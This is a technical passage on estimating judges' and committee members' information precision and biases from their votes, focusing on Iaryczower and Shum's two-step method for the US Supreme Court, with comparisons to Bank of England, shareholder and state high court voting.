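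The majority needed to pass a proposal varies across company shareholder votes. Maug and Rydqvist (2003), in *Do Shareholders Vote Strategically?*, studied 14,548 management proposals from 1994 to 2003, of which 527 needed more than a simple majority. If shareholders vote sincerely, the required majority should not affect support. If they vote strategically, support should rise with the required majority to offset the stricter rule. Compared with proposals that needed one half, support was 3.5 percentage points higher for those that needed two thirds and 6.3 points higher for those that needed four fifths.

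The main doubt is whether the two groups of proposals were alike. Among companies on the New York and American stock exchanges, only 10 of 6,923 pay plans needed a supermajority, compared with 103 of 663 mergers and other restructurings. Restructurings also drew more support, 97% compared with 84% for pay plans, among non-routine proposals decided on the votes cast for and against. The main regression does not control for the type of proposal. Maug and Rydqvist compared pairs of proposals from the same meeting, one under each kind of rule, to exclude the possibility that managers campaign harder before some meetings, and the effect remained. But the two proposals in a pair could be of different types.

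Changes in membership offer a similar test. Suppose new colleagues with a pivot ratio of 0.20, like Kennedy's in basic rights cases, replaced Breyer's colleagues in economics cases. If Breyer were sincere, his vote probabilities would stay at 0.934 and 0.140. If he were strategic and his bias stayed at 0.391, his cutoff would rise from 0.42 to 0.61 and the probabilities would fall to about 0.85 and 0.06.

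Iaryczower and Shum tested informally whether justices vote strategically. They added to the first step of the estimation the average ideology and qualifications of each justice's eight colleagues, as scored from newspaper editorials at the time of nomination. These averages should not affect the votes of sincere justices. They were statistically significant in basic rights and criminal cases, the two larger groups, but not in economics or federalism cases. Iaryczower and Shum concluded that strategic voting seems appropriate for the two larger groups. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a justice whose colleagues persuade her in discussion would also vote differently with different colleagues, and the mix of cases changes over the same decades as the membership.

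For the Bank of England, Hansen and colleagues estimated both models on about two thirds of the meetings and predicted the votes in the rest, using four different splits. The sincere model's average error was 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points smaller. The models can differ in this test because Hansen and colleagues average each group's bias over meetings. With bias held fixed, the models imply different responses as the public evidence for high rates grows stronger or weaker. The sincere model's advantage is small, and the test assumes that members' preferences are as stable as the averaging requires.

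### Two numbers for two parameters

The first step estimates two vote probabilities per member, and the second step uses them to recover two parameters, the member's precision and cutoff. Iaryczower and Shum note that they therefore describe each justice's signal with a single parameter. With more parameters, different sets of values would fit the same votes. Maug and Rydqvist faced the same limit and assumed that shareholders' signals are equally accurate whether a proposal is good or bad.

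Breyer's votes show how much the estimates depend on the description. Every row of the table assumes a prior of 0.610 and sincere voting, and reproduces his vote probabilities of 0.934 and 0.140 exactly. In every row, precision is the inverse of the standard deviation of the noise.

| Noise in the signal | Precision | Cutoff s* | Bias π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal in both states | 2.59 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
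| Logistic, equal in both states | 2.46 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Double exponential, equal in both states | 2.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Normal, less noise in state 1 | 3.01 in state 1, 2.16 in state 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Normal, less noise in state 0 | 2.15 in state 1, 3.60 in state 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The logistic and double exponential curves have fatter tails than the normal curve, so extreme signals are more common. Switching to them lowers the estimate of Breyer's bias by 0.03 to 0.05, which is about one standard error. Letting the noise differ between the states affects the estimate far more. His votes are consistent with good cases being easier to recognise than bad ones, and also with the reverse, and his bias could lie on either side of neutral depending on which is true.

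A preference for agreeing with the majority would also need its own parameter. Suppose a justice loses k whenever the others outvote her. At these estimates the majority is almost always right, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as being right. Her votes then follow an effective standard of proof of about (π + k)/(1 + 2k), which is closer to one half than π is. Justice John Paul Stevens's estimated bias of 0.63 in the economics cases fits either a justice who has that bias and doesn't mind dissenting, or one who has a bias of 0.89 and minds being outvoted as much as the two kinds of legal error combined (k = 1).

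The same problem arises outside committees. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) studied individual decision-makers, including voters in elections, whose information the researcher does not observe. Wrong assumptions about that information could produce estimates of preferences far from the true values. Several conclusions about voters depended on particular assumptions and no longer clearly held without them.

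### The scale of bias

Even when the model is right, the votes determine only how a member weighs one mistake against the other, because doubling the loss from both would not change any vote. For Breyer, the odds of 0.90 mean that wrongly ruling for the plaintiff is 90% as bad as wrongly ruling for the defendant. Writing the two losses as π and 1 − π gives him a bias, π, of 0.474. In their 2015 paper, Hansen and colleagues point out that this form is common but arbitrary, since any increasing function of π could replace π. If the losses were π² and 1 − π², the same votes would give Breyer a bias of 0.69.

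The usual choice has the advantage that π is also the probability a member requires before voting 1. The order of the members is the same on any such scale, but the distances between them are not. For example, if one pair of members has biases of 0.50 and 0.60 and another has biases of 0.90 and 0.97, the first pair is further apart when measured by π, by 0.10 against 0.07. Measured by the odds, π/(1 − π), the second pair is much further apart, at 9 and 32 against 1 and 1.5 for the first. On the inverted odds, (1 − π)/π, which Hansen and colleagues use for the Supreme Court, the first pair is again further apart.

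## Why prior beliefs, bias and case selection are hard to separate

A member who votes 1 readily may have a low standard of proof, or she may have expected from the start that 1 would be the right answer. Her votes cannot show which. Rearranging the formula for the sincere cutoff puts everything that her votes determine on the right:

ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = θ²(s* − 1/2).

The left-hand side is the difference between her bias and her prior, both in log odds, and the right-hand side depends only on her two vote probabilities. For Justice Breyer in the economics cases, the difference is about −0.55, so the odds he requires before voting for the plaintiff are 0.58 times the odds he starts with. Each row of the table fits his votes equally well.

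| Breyer's prior ρ | Implied bias π | How he would look |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.37 | Favours plaintiffs |
| 0.61 | 0.47 | Nearly neutral |
| 0.70 | 0.57 | Favours defendants |

The ambiguity arises because a member multiplies how bad a possible mistake is by how likely it is. Doubling her initial odds for the defendant changes her votes in exactly the same way as doubling the harm she sees in wrongly ruling against him. The problem remains under strategic voting, where the difference for Breyer becomes about −0.89 and his bias runs from 0.29 at an even prior to 0.49 at a prior of 0.70.

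The disagreements between justices are just as ambiguous. Iaryczower and Shum estimate a bias of 0.64 for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor in these cases and 0.47 for Breyer. Each would have voted as they did if both were neutral but O'Connor thought the law favoured 47% of such plaintiffs and Breyer thought it favoured 63%, with the other seven justices in between. So the votes are compatible with nine neutral justices who disagree only about how often plaintiffs are right. This assumes normally distributed signals. Deb and Renou point out that if private signals can take any form, members with identical preferences could produce any voting record.

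### One prior, shared and correct

Iaryczower and Shum deal with this problem by using ρ in two ways. In the first step, ρ is the share of cases on the docket in which the state is 1. In the second step, it is the probability each justice assigns to that state before studying the case. Using one number for both assumes that all the justices start with the same belief and that this belief is correct.

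If the justices share a prior but the value used for it is wrong, every estimated bias shifts by the same amount in log odds. The order of the justices and the ratios between the odds they require stay the same. For example, the odds that Justice Stevens requires in economics cases are about 1.9 times Breyer's, whatever the shared prior is. If the justices have different priors, even their order can't be determined.

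Iaryczower and Shum note that a common prior is standard in this literature, though Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi's 1996 model of juries put bias in the prior. A common prior is a reasonable assumption for a court because the justices know the same case law and have heard many of the same cases, and the model already treats their different readings of a case as private signals. An attentive justice could also estimate the frequency of state 1 from her colleagues' votes, as the econometrician does.

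A justice could learn from her colleagues' votes, but only if she accepted that agreement among them tracks the law. If she thinks that plaintiffs usually deserve to win, she can instead conclude that her colleagues are often wrong, and no later event will correct her. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that employers and other evaluators can keep mistaken beliefs when they get little or no feedback on their decisions.

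Central bankers get more feedback than judges, since new inflation figures arrive every month. Outsiders also publish forecasts before each meeting, and the Bank of England study uses such public expectations to measure the prior. But inflation depends partly on the rate the committee chose, so members never directly observe what inflation would have been under another rate. Members with different theories of how interest rates affect prices can keep different priors after seeing the same history.

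Iaryczower and Shum's estimates for basic rights cases show how much conclusions about bias depend on judges having correct prior beliefs. The estimated prior is 0.57 when both parties are private, 0.78 when the US government brings the appeal and 0.36 when the government is the defendant. Justice Scalia's estimated bias follows it closely, at 0.45, 0.76 and 0.26 respectively. Iaryczower and Shum conclude that he is sceptical of the government's side, because he demands strong evidence to rule for it and little to rule against it.

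The other eight justices' biases move in the same way, to between 0.76 and 0.79 when the government appeals and between 0.27 and 0.30 when it defends. If the justices instead began every case with a prior of 0.57, regardless of the parties, Scalia's bias would be 0.45 in the private cases, 0.54 when the government appeals and 0.45 when it defends. Nearly all of his apparent scepticism would disappear. His votes are equally consistent with a justice who knows that the government's appeals are usually sound and holds them to a higher standard, and with one who pays little attention to how often the government is right.

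### Letting priors differ between justices

Iaryczower and Shum tried to let both the prior and the bias vary across justices, but they report that the estimates were "poorly behaved". They attribute this to different priors destroying the mixture structure of the likelihood, on which the first step relies. They suggest that a larger set of cases might help if it included facts that affect how a justice votes but not her prior.

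The explanation fails if the state has one true frequency, λ. The probability of a vote pattern is then the same mixture as before, with λ in place of ρ. A justice's prior affects her cutoff, and through it her γ1 and γ0, but not how often the law favours the plaintiff. The first step can therefore estimate λ and all the vote probabilities even if no two justices have the same prior. The mixture would fail only if each justice's prior were also a mixing weight, but one case cannot have nine different frequencies of state 1. Giving each justice a separate mixture would treat their votes as independent, as if each were judging a different case.

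The second step can produce false estimates of bias when members' priors differ. Suppose two members are both neutral and have a precision of 2, on a committee where the state is 1 in 60% of cases. One believes this frequency is 50% and the other believes it is 70%. Their cutoffs are 0.50 and 0.29, which give the first member vote probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16 and the second 0.92 and 0.28. With enough colleagues and cases, the first step recovers these probabilities and λ = 0.6 correctly. The second step then assigns both members a prior of 0.6. This gives an estimated bias of 0.60 for the first and 0.39 for the second, so the two neutral members appear to lean in opposite directions.

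For a court of nine, the first step estimates 19 numbers. With individual priors the model has 28 unknowns, because each justice has a precision, a bias and a prior, and the state has its own frequency. The likelihood is then flat along nine curves, one for each justice, so a search routine can move along them without changing the fit. That alone would explain poorly behaved estimates. More cases would not help, because they would only make the estimates of the same 19 numbers more accurate.

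Using extra facts, as Iaryczower and Shum suggest, would reveal changes in a justice's bias but not its starting level. Suppose that some feature of a case changes a justice's standard of proof but not her prior, and raises the difference between their log odds by 0.4. The odds she requires then rise by about half. For a justice with Breyer's votes, this could be a rise in bias from 0.37 to 0.46 or from 0.57 to 0.67.

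Facts that move beliefs but not preferences have the same limit, but they can be used to test whether a justice's prior responds correctly to the facts of a case. If such a fact raises the true frequency λ, a justice with correct beliefs will raise her prior to match, and the difference between her bias and her prior will fall by the rise in the log odds of λ. A smaller fall means that she underreacts. The test does not detect a justice who is always too optimistic about plaintiffs by the same amount in log odds, and her constant error would look like bias.

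Facts that affect a justice's beliefs but not their preferences are hard to find. Who the parties are might affect both, as in Scalia's case. Whether the lower courts agreed seems a better candidate, since it is hard to see why it would change how much a justice minds a mistake. In economics cases, Iaryczower and Shum estimate that agreement between the lower courts raises the prior for the party that appealed, from about 0.54 to 0.61 in the Rehnquist Court's private statutory cases. This is surprising, because agreement ought to be evidence that the lower courts were right. The likely reason is that the justices seldom take a case in which the lower courts agreed unless they suspect that both were wrong.

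### Which cases reach the Court

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases. In *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, Kastellec and Lax (2008) list the steps before that choice: a dispute must go to trial without a settlement, the loser must appeal, the parties must again fail to settle, and one of them must pay for a petition that competes with thousands of others. Each step filters cases differently. The federal courts of appeals reversed about 30% of the decisions they reviewed in published cases over the twentieth century, while the Supreme Court reversed about 60%. Since 2007 the Supreme Court's average has been 71%, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*.

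Selection can produce a high prior from a pool of mostly weak petitions. Suppose the law favours the petitioner in 10% of petitions. Each justice's first impression favours the petitioner with probability 0.9 if the law does and 0.2 if it does not. The Court needs four votes to take a case, and in this example a justice votes to take it whenever her impression favours the petitioner. The Court will hear almost every good petition and about 9% of the bad ones, so the law will favour the petitioner in 56% of the cases on its docket.

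This would cause no problem if the Court's choice of cases depended only on the state. The prior would describe the cases on the docket, and justices who know their own docket would use it. But in the example, the justices' impressions determine which cases they hear. If their final votes matched those impressions, each justice would vote for the petitioner in 47% of the heard cases in which the law favoured the other side, compared with 20% of all such petitions. Even a researcher who knew the vote probabilities in heard cases exactly would compute a precision of 1.35 instead of 2.12.

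The votes would also be dependent within that state. Every such case needed at least four supporters, so if one justice opposed the petitioner, the others are more likely to have been in favour. The covariance between any two votes would be −0.027, whereas conditional independence requires a covariance of zero. Briefs and oral argument change some minds and weaken this dependence, but some of it remains as long as first impressions still influence the final votes.

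Iaryczower and Shum do not model the choice of cases. They let the prior absorb its effects and warn that their estimates of ρ apply only to the courts they come from. To capture changes in selection, they let the prior depend on who was chief justice. In private economics cases about statutory interpretation where the lower courts agreed, the estimated prior is 7 percentage points lower under Chief Justice Burger than under Chief Justice Warren, 11 points lower under Rehnquist and 14 points lower under Roberts. Only the Rehnquist coefficient is more than two standard errors from zero, and the Roberts estimate, the largest, is based on 46 economics cases. In basic rights cases, the prior is between 1 and 6 points higher than under Warren.

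These adjustments keep a change in the docket from being mistaken for a change in bias. With the Warren Court's prior of 0.72, Breyer's votes would imply a bias of 0.60 instead of 0.47. The adjustments are right only if the justices' beliefs changed along with the docket.

The coefficients also don't show why the prior moved. Iaryczower and Shum treat a difference in the prior between chief justices as a sign of selection, since random selection would leave no difference. But the prior would also fall if lower courts made fewer mistakes or if lawyers brought weaker appeals. Overley (2026) reported in *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* that the justices found fault with appeals courts less often in the term that ended that summer than in several terms before it. Better lower-court rulings, a different choice of cases or a greater willingness to affirm could each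 explain this.

A coefficient for the chief justice also stays constant while that person presides. Rehnquist presided over six different nine-member courts in the data. In *Case selection and Supreme Court pivots*, Sasso and Judd (2022) model the replacement of the justice whose vote decides whether the Court hears a case. In their model, a court with a more extreme justice in that position hears cases with more moderate precedents. The docket can therefore change when an associate justice retires, and a coefficient for the chief justice would not capture that change.

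Kastellec and Lax measured how much case selection can distort a different method, which predicts decisions from the facts of a case. Using data on police searches, they simulated a Supreme Court with known preferences and let it choose cases by various strategies. They then compared the preferences a researcher would infer with the true ones. Selection caused moderate to severe errors in estimates of how liberal the Court and its members were.

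Kastellec and Lax also found signs of the problem in real decisions. Earlier research had used the Supreme Court's rulings to predict how it would decide search cases from the courts of appeals, and had counted appeals court rulings that went against the prediction as disobedience. In 42% of these rulings, the judges had also gone against their own ideological leanings. Judges have little reason to defy the Supreme Court to reach a result they dislike, so Kastellec and Lax attribute the pattern to errors in the predictions, which were based on an unrepresentative set of cases. Their simulations do not include private signals, so the size of the simulated errors does not carry over to estimates of precision and bias.

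Monetary policy committees avoid most of this problem, because they meet on a fixed calendar and vote on the interest rate every time.

### Random assignment and measured beliefs

Where courts assign cases to judges at random, differences in the cases cannot explain differences between the judges. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes how Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in this way. Their measure of discrimination combines biased preferences, biased beliefs and the accurate use of group averages, so it does not by itself separate biased preferences from biased beliefs. The nine Supreme Court justices all hear the same cases, so they can be compared fairly without random assignment, which would be more useful for judges who rarely sit together. Random assignment does not ensure that judges in either setting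 know how often the state is 1.

Random assignment has also helped researchers separate skill from thresholds. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. Patients were assigned almost at random, so the radiologists faced similar rates of illness, and later medical records showed some of the cases they had missed. Differences in diagnosis rates could then reflect differences in skill as well as in willingness to diagnose. But a radiologist who overestimates how common pneumonia is will diagnose it as readily as one who is especially afraid of missing it, so a threshold still reflects both beliefs and preferences.

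Studies of judges often assume away differences in skill. In a judge-leniency design, researchers use the random assignment of strict and lenient judges to measure, for example, the effect of prison on later crime. They usually assume that a strict judge would jail everyone whom a lenient judge would jail. Chan and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming that all judges have the same signal. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) relaxes this assumption by letting judges with different recorded characteristics have different signals.

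Panels on which several judges vote on the same defendant provide a direct check on how far disagreements about the ranking of cases distort estimates of a policy's effects. *Monotonicity among Judges* (Sigstad, 2026) uses more than 2,900 such cases from five settings, including the US Supreme Court and courts in Norway and São Paulo. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) summarises the result as a "green light" for using random assignment of judges to evaluate policy. The result leaves open whether a strict judge has a low standard of proof or a low opinion of defendants.

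Bohren and colleagues studied that last question in a hiring experiment. Participants acting as employers saw profiles of workers who had answered a set of questions, and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. They offered less to Americans than to Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. When asked what they expected, the employers predicted that Americans would do much worse, and this mistake explained most of the gap. After learning the true averages, they changed their offers in the direction the correction implied. A researcher who assumed that the employers had correct beliefs would have attributed the gap to prejudice.

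Without the question about beliefs, many combinations of preferences and beliefs would have explained the same offers, just as many combinations of prior and bias fit Breyer's votes. Bohren and colleagues reviewed economics papers on discrimination published in ten journals between 1990 and 2018 and found that fewer than 7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

They also propose giving evaluators more information about each worker. When quality can take many values, enough information outweighs a mistaken belief about a group's average, while a stricter hiring standard for that group remains visible. This remedy fails in the committee model, where the state has only two values. A member votes 1 when the combined evidence from her signals exceeds her bias minus her prior, all measured in log odds. Extra signals change only the evidence, so the prior and the bias lose influence at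 the same rate.

The remaining option is to measure a member's beliefs directly. A probability she stated just before voting would be more useful than her prior, because it would already include her private signal and researchers would not need a model of signals to interpret it. If she put the probability of state 1 at 0.6 and voted 1, her bias under sincere voting would be at most 0.6. If she voted 0 at 0.55 in a similar case, it would be above 0.55. Supreme Court justices do not publish such probabilities. Members of the US Federal Open Market Committee come closer, since they submit individual forecasts of inflation and growth, but a researcher still needs an economic model to convert a forecast into a probability that the higher rate is right.

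## Estimates for the US Supreme Court and state high courts

The largest body of estimates from the two-step method comes from the study that introduced it. Iaryczower and Shum used 5,390 Supreme Court decisions from the 1953 to 2008 terms in which nine justices voted. The 31 justices in the data served under Chief Justices Earl Warren, Warren Burger, William Rehnquist and John Roberts. Of the cases, 2,447 concern basic rights, 1,334 criminal matters, 1,203 economics and 406 federalism, which includes federal taxation. Iaryczower and Shum fitted the model separately to each area, so a justice's precision and bias can differ from one area to another.

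For each case, the data record whether each side was a private party, a local or state government, or the federal government. They also record whether the lower courts agreed, who was chief justice, and whether the case concerned the meaning of a federal statute, its constitutionality or something else. For each justice, they give years as a judge before joining the Court, years on the Court, the party of the nominating president, and the ideology and qualifications scores based on newspaper editorials.

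### Letting probabilities vary from case to case

The first step has to estimate a prior for every kind of case and two vote probabilities for every justice in it. Iaryczower and Shum use logit formulas, which add up a score from the recorded facts and convert it into a number between 0 and 1. For the prior, with x as the score,

ρ = exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)).

In economics cases the score starts at 0.341. Agreement between the lower courts adds 0.305, a question about a federal statute adds 0.302, and having Rehnquist as chief justice subtracts 0.502. The total is 0.446, which gives the prior of 0.61 for Justice Breyer's benchmark cases. If the federal government is the defendant instead of a private party, the score falls by 0.691 and the prior drops to 0.44.

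A second score, built from facts about the case and the justice, gives γ0 in the same way. A third score gives a fraction Λ between 0 and 1, and

γ1 = γ0 + (1 − γ0)Λ.

This keeps γ1 at or above γ0. Each issue area has 47 coefficients: 11 for the prior and 18 for each vote probability.

The formulas apply the same coefficients to every justice's experience, nominating party and editorial scores, so two justices with the same recorded traits would get the same estimates. When Iaryczower and Shum set all the recorded traits to the average of the 1994–2004 Court, all nine justices had a bias of 0.65 in basic rights cases. The estimates can therefore miss differences between individual justices. Justice Stevens belonged to the Court's liberal wing and Justice O'Connor was a moderate, but both were Republican nominees with fairly low ideology scores. Their estimates in basic rights cases are almost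 identical, with γ1 at 0.847 and 0.849 and γ0 at 0.237 and 0.231.

The coefficients also raise doubts about whether precision measures expertise. In basic rights and criminal cases, estimated precision falls with a justice's qualifications score, earlier experience as a judge and years on the Court, although one would expect experienced and well-qualified justices to have better information. In the benchmark criminal cases of 1994–2004, Justice Thomas, who had one year of earlier judicial experience and a qualifications score of 0.415, has a precision of 3.34. Justice Ginsburg, with 13 years and a perfect score, has 0.76. The likely reason is that the method assigns a low precision to justices who often disagree with the majority.

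The criminal estimates also apply to an unusual kind of criminal case. For comparability, Iaryczower and Shum report most results for statutory cases between private parties in which the lower courts agreed. Only five of the 232 criminal cases decided by the 1994–2004 Court fit that description. When the federal government is the plaintiff, the estimated prior in criminal cases rises from 0.33 to 0.92.

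### How often evidence overturns a leaning

Iaryczower and Shum wanted to know how much the facts of a case matter to a justice who already has a leaning. Without a private signal, a sincere justice would vote for the plaintiff if the prior is at least as high as her bias, and for the defendant otherwise. FLEX is the probability that she votes against this leaning once she has seen her signal:

FLEX = ρ(1 − γ1) + (1 − ρ)(1 − γ0) if ρ ≥ π,

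FLEX = ργ1 + (1 − ρ)γ0 if ρ < π.

Breyer's bias in economics cases is below the prior, so he leans towards the plaintiff. His FLEX is 0.610 × 0.066 + 0.390 × 0.860, or 38%. The following averages across all 31 justices are for the benchmark type of case and assume sincere voting.

| Issue area | Prior ρ | Bias π | Precision θ | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rights | 0.58 | 0.43 | 2.02 | 38% |
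| Economics | 0.66 | 0.63 | 2.12 | 48% |
| Criminal | 0.39 | 0.27 | 1.92 | 47% |
| Federalism | 0.61 | 0.53 | 2.61 | 44% |

The mean of the four areas is 44%, which Iaryczower and Shum describe as the share of cases in which a justice's private assessment changes her initial leaning. More precisely, it is an average of model predictions for one type of case, with the four areas weighted equally. Weighting them by number of cases would give 43%. Averages for individual justices range from 36% for Ginsburg to 53% for Harold Burton, who sat until 1958. Three of the four chief justices are among the seven highest, and the fourth, Roberts, is in the lower half.

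A high FLEX does not necessarily mean that a justice is open-minded. A perfectly informed justice would vote against her leaning whenever it was wrong. If the law favoured plaintiffs in 61% of cases, her FLEX would be 39% with a leaning towards plaintiffs and 61% with a leaning towards defendants, although she would cast the same votes either way.

FLEX therefore jumps when a justice's bias crosses the prior. In the economics cases of 1994–2004, Chief Justice Rehnquist's estimated bias is 0.603, just below the prior of 0.610, and Justice Kennedy's is 0.612, just above it. Both vote for the plaintiff 58% of the time, but Rehnquist's FLEX is 42% and Kennedy's is 58%, because Rehnquist counts as leaning towards plaintiffs and Kennedy towards defendants. The gap between their biases is far smaller than the standard errors. When the model assumes strategic voting, Kennedy's estimated bias is 0.455,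 which would put his FLEX at 42% as well.

The jump also accounts for the low FLEX in basic rights cases. Iaryczower and Shum attribute it to ideology, which they expect to matter more there. In economics cases, 15 of the 31 justices have a FLEX above one half. With a prior above one half, this can happen only if a justice leans towards the defendant while the law more often favours the plaintiff. FLEX averages 59% for those 15 justices and 39% for the other 16, which is almost the same as the basic rights figure. So the difference between the two areas comes from the direction in which those 15 justices lean, and it is weak evidence that justices pay less attention to the facts in rights cases.

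### Did appointments become more political?

FLEX fell by about 40% between the Warren and Roberts Courts in economics and federalism cases. In basic rights and criminal cases it first rose and then fell, by about 20% and 16%, under Rehnquist and Roberts. Many observers think Supreme Court nominations became more ideological after 1987, when the Senate rejected Robert Bork. Iaryczower and Shum see the fall in FLEX as confirming this, because it extended to all four areas only after Bork's defeat.

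Much of the fall in economics cases comes from the jump. Warren has a FLEX of 59% in these cases and Roberts 36%. But Warren's bias of 0.78 is above his Court's prior of 0.72, so he leans towards defendants, while Roberts leans towards plaintiffs. Their estimated shares of votes for the plaintiff are much closer, at 59% and 64%.

Basic rights cases offer a cleaner comparison because the average justice leans towards plaintiffs in both periods. In these cases, the seven justices who joined after Bork's defeat, from Kennedy to Alito, have an average FLEX of 40%, compared with 37% for the 24 earlier justices. A lower FLEX would be expected for the newer justices if political appointments had made them less responsive to evidence. Averaged across all four areas, the newer justices do score lower, at 41% against 45%, but those averages include the economics scores.

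The low FLEX of the newest justices also does not suggest that they ignored the facts. Roberts and Alito each have a FLEX of 37% in basic rights cases. A perfectly informed justice who leaned towards plaintiffs would have a FLEX of 38% at the Roberts Court's estimated prior of 0.62, and 43% at the Rehnquist Court's prior of 0.57. A change in the docket could therefore have lowered FLEX by about an eighth without any change in the justices. The estimated rise in the prior is uncertain, because the data include only 77 basic rights cases from the Roberts Court.

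The number of nine-vote cases the Court decided also fell over the same period, from about 133 a term in 1981–85 to about 81 a term in 1994–2004, and the Court may not have dropped cases at random. The FLEX scores are consistent with appointments having become more political, but the scores would probably look much the same if appointments had not.

### Error rates and a unanimity rule

The first step also gives an estimate of how often the whole Court is wrong. In basic rights cases, the total error rate is mostly between 2% and 6% for the Warren Courts and the first Burger Court in the data, but above 10% for four of the Warren Courts. It is below 2% for all later Courts. Most of the errors are rulings for plaintiffs when the law favoured the defendant.

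In the economics cases of 1994–2004, the published vote probabilities imply that the Court errs in about 0.3% of cases, although individual justices vote wrongly about 13% of the time. If justices' mistakes were independent, five of nine would seldom make the same one. Their mistakes probably are not independent, since close votes are far more common than the model predicts. The first step of the estimation also infers which side the law favoured from the justices' votes, so the estimates rarely imply that the majority was wrong. Even after a 5–4 vote for the plaintiff, the estimated probability that the law favoured the plaintiff is about 86%. The 0.3% error rate therefore mostly measures how consistently the justices agree.

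Iaryczower and Shum used the same probabilities to ask what would happen if a ruling for the plaintiff required all nine votes. When the law favours the plaintiff, a sincere justice still votes for the plaintiff with her own probability γ1, and independence makes the probability that all nine do so the product of the nine. The Court rules wrongly in every other case, so its error rate in that state is

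1 − ∏γ1.

The formula printed in the paper, 1 − ∏(1 − γ1), is the probability that at least one justice votes for the plaintiff. It cannot be the error rate, because justices who always recognised a good case would all have γ1 = 1, and the formula would then give an error rate of 100%.

For the nine justices in the 1994–2004 economics cases, the correct product is

0.859 × 0.892 × 0.933 × 0.840 × 0.822 × 0.934 × 0.853 × 0.904 × 0.898 = 0.319.

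Subtracting this from 1 gives the 68% error rate already quoted for Breyer's court. The Court would almost never wrongly rule for a plaintiff, since all nine justices would have to be mistaken at once. With a prior of 0.61, the total error rate would be about 42%. The printed formula would give practically 100% for the first error rate and 61% for the total.

The mistake seems to affect only the printed formula, not the calculations. The later study of state courts contains the same formula, but its reported figures fit the correct one. Iaryczower and Shum also plot the error rates under unanimity for basic rights cases on a scale that ends at 60%, but the printed formula would give 62% for the Burger Courts.

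If the justices vote strategically, their lower cutoffs under unanimity would lead the Court to rule wrongly for plaintiffs more often than under majority rule. Unanimity also raises the total error rate in this model in all four issue areas, especially for the Warren Courts. This result agrees with the theoretical findings on juries. The size of the increase is less certain because both models treat the justices' mistakes as independent.

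### Why expertise changes the response to the prior

The first step also ignores the fact that poorly informed justices react more strongly to a change in the prior, and this weakness affects the estimates of bias more directly.

If the prior rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance that a neutral justice with precision 1 wrongly votes for the plaintiff rises from 0.31 to 0.64. For a neutral justice with precision 3, it rises only from 0.07 to 0.11. These are increases of about 1.4 and 0.6 on the logit scale. But in Iaryczower and Shum's formulas, a fact about the case changes every justice's score on that scale by the same amount. Agreement between the lower courts, for example, lowers every justice's score for γ0 by 0.673 in economics cases.

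Hansen and colleagues added interaction terms that multiply facts about the case by facts about the justice, so the effect of a case's features can depend on who is judging it. In their simulated committees, five members had a bias of 2/3 and four had a bias of 1/3, with a random prior between 0.2 and 0.8 for each decision. They varied the gap in noise between the two groups and simulated each setting 1,000 times.

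When the groups were equally well informed, the interaction terms made little difference. With noise levels of 0.7 and 1.3, they cut the errors of 87% and 47% described earlier to about 3%. The simulation was favourable to the correction because the only recorded facts were the true prior and each member's group, neither of which is so clear in real data.

Hansen and colleagues then re-estimated the Supreme Court model for basic rights and economics cases, using the same votes from 1953 to 2008. Their printed threshold reverses the role of π, so their (1 − π)/π is the odds in the plaintiff's favour that a justice requires before voting for the plaintiff. The following table gives the distribution of these odds across the 31 justices.

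| Cases | First step | Lowest | Median | Highest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rights | Original | 0.275 | 1.792 | 2.509 | 0.451 |
| Basic rights | With interactions | 0.290 | 0.851 | 1.240 | 0.056 |
| Economics | Original | 0.294 | 0.881 | 1.567 | 0.123 |
| Economics | With interactions | 0.333 | 0.719 | 1.431 | 0.068 |

In basic rights cases, the correction narrows the spread in bias and lowers the median odds from 1.792 to 0.851. The median justice then requires a probability of 0.46, rather than 0.64, before ruling for the plaintiff, so a clear lean towards defendants becomes a slight lean towards plaintiffs. The spread in information also narrows, as the lowest precision rises from 0.80 to 1.38 and the highest falls from 2.78 to 2.41.

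FLEX depends on whether a justice's bias is above or below the prior, and changes this large would probably move many justices from one side to the other. Hansen and colleagues did not recompute FLEX or the error rates, so the published figures come from the original first step. They also warn against making the first step as flexible as possible, because too many terms can make the second-step estimates less accurate in samples of this size. They chose their interaction terms because the model predicts them.

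### Elected and appointed state judges

US states choose the judges of their highest courts in different ways, which makes these courts useful for studying whether elections affect the quality of judging. Iaryczower and colleagues applied the two-step method to 5,958 criminal cases from 1995 to 1998, each heard by a full court of five to nine judges. State 1 means that the court should overturn the lower court's decision, and a high bias means reluctance to overturn it.

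They sorted the states into four systems. Judges in 22 states won their seats in competitive elections. Another 16 states appointed judges and later held retention elections, in which voters decide only whether a judge stays. In eight states, elected officials decided on reappointment, and in four, appointments were effectively for life. The estimates below assume sincere voting.

| System | Precision θ | Bias π | FLEX | Court's error rate |
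|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive election | 2.61 | 0.61 | 37% | 0.3% |
| Appointment, then retention election | 2.73 | 0.66 | 36% | 0.5% |
| Appointment, then reappointment by officials | 3.57 | 0.69 | 48% | 0.0% |
| Appointment for life | 3.73 | 0.90 | 61% | 0.2% |

Judges who never face voters have 39% higher precision than elected judges and 33% higher precision than judges who face retention elections. Iaryczower and colleagues conclude that judges shielded from voters are better informed, more willing to change their minds and less often wrong.

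The finding about precision is the most robust. It holds when every state is assigned the same mix of cases and the same political climate, and when votes are recoded as for or against the prosecution. With the recoded votes, precision ranges from 2.73 for elected judges to 5.44 for life appointees. The 5.44 estimate is fragile because it is based on four states and a γ1 of 0.995, close to the point where precision becomes infinite.

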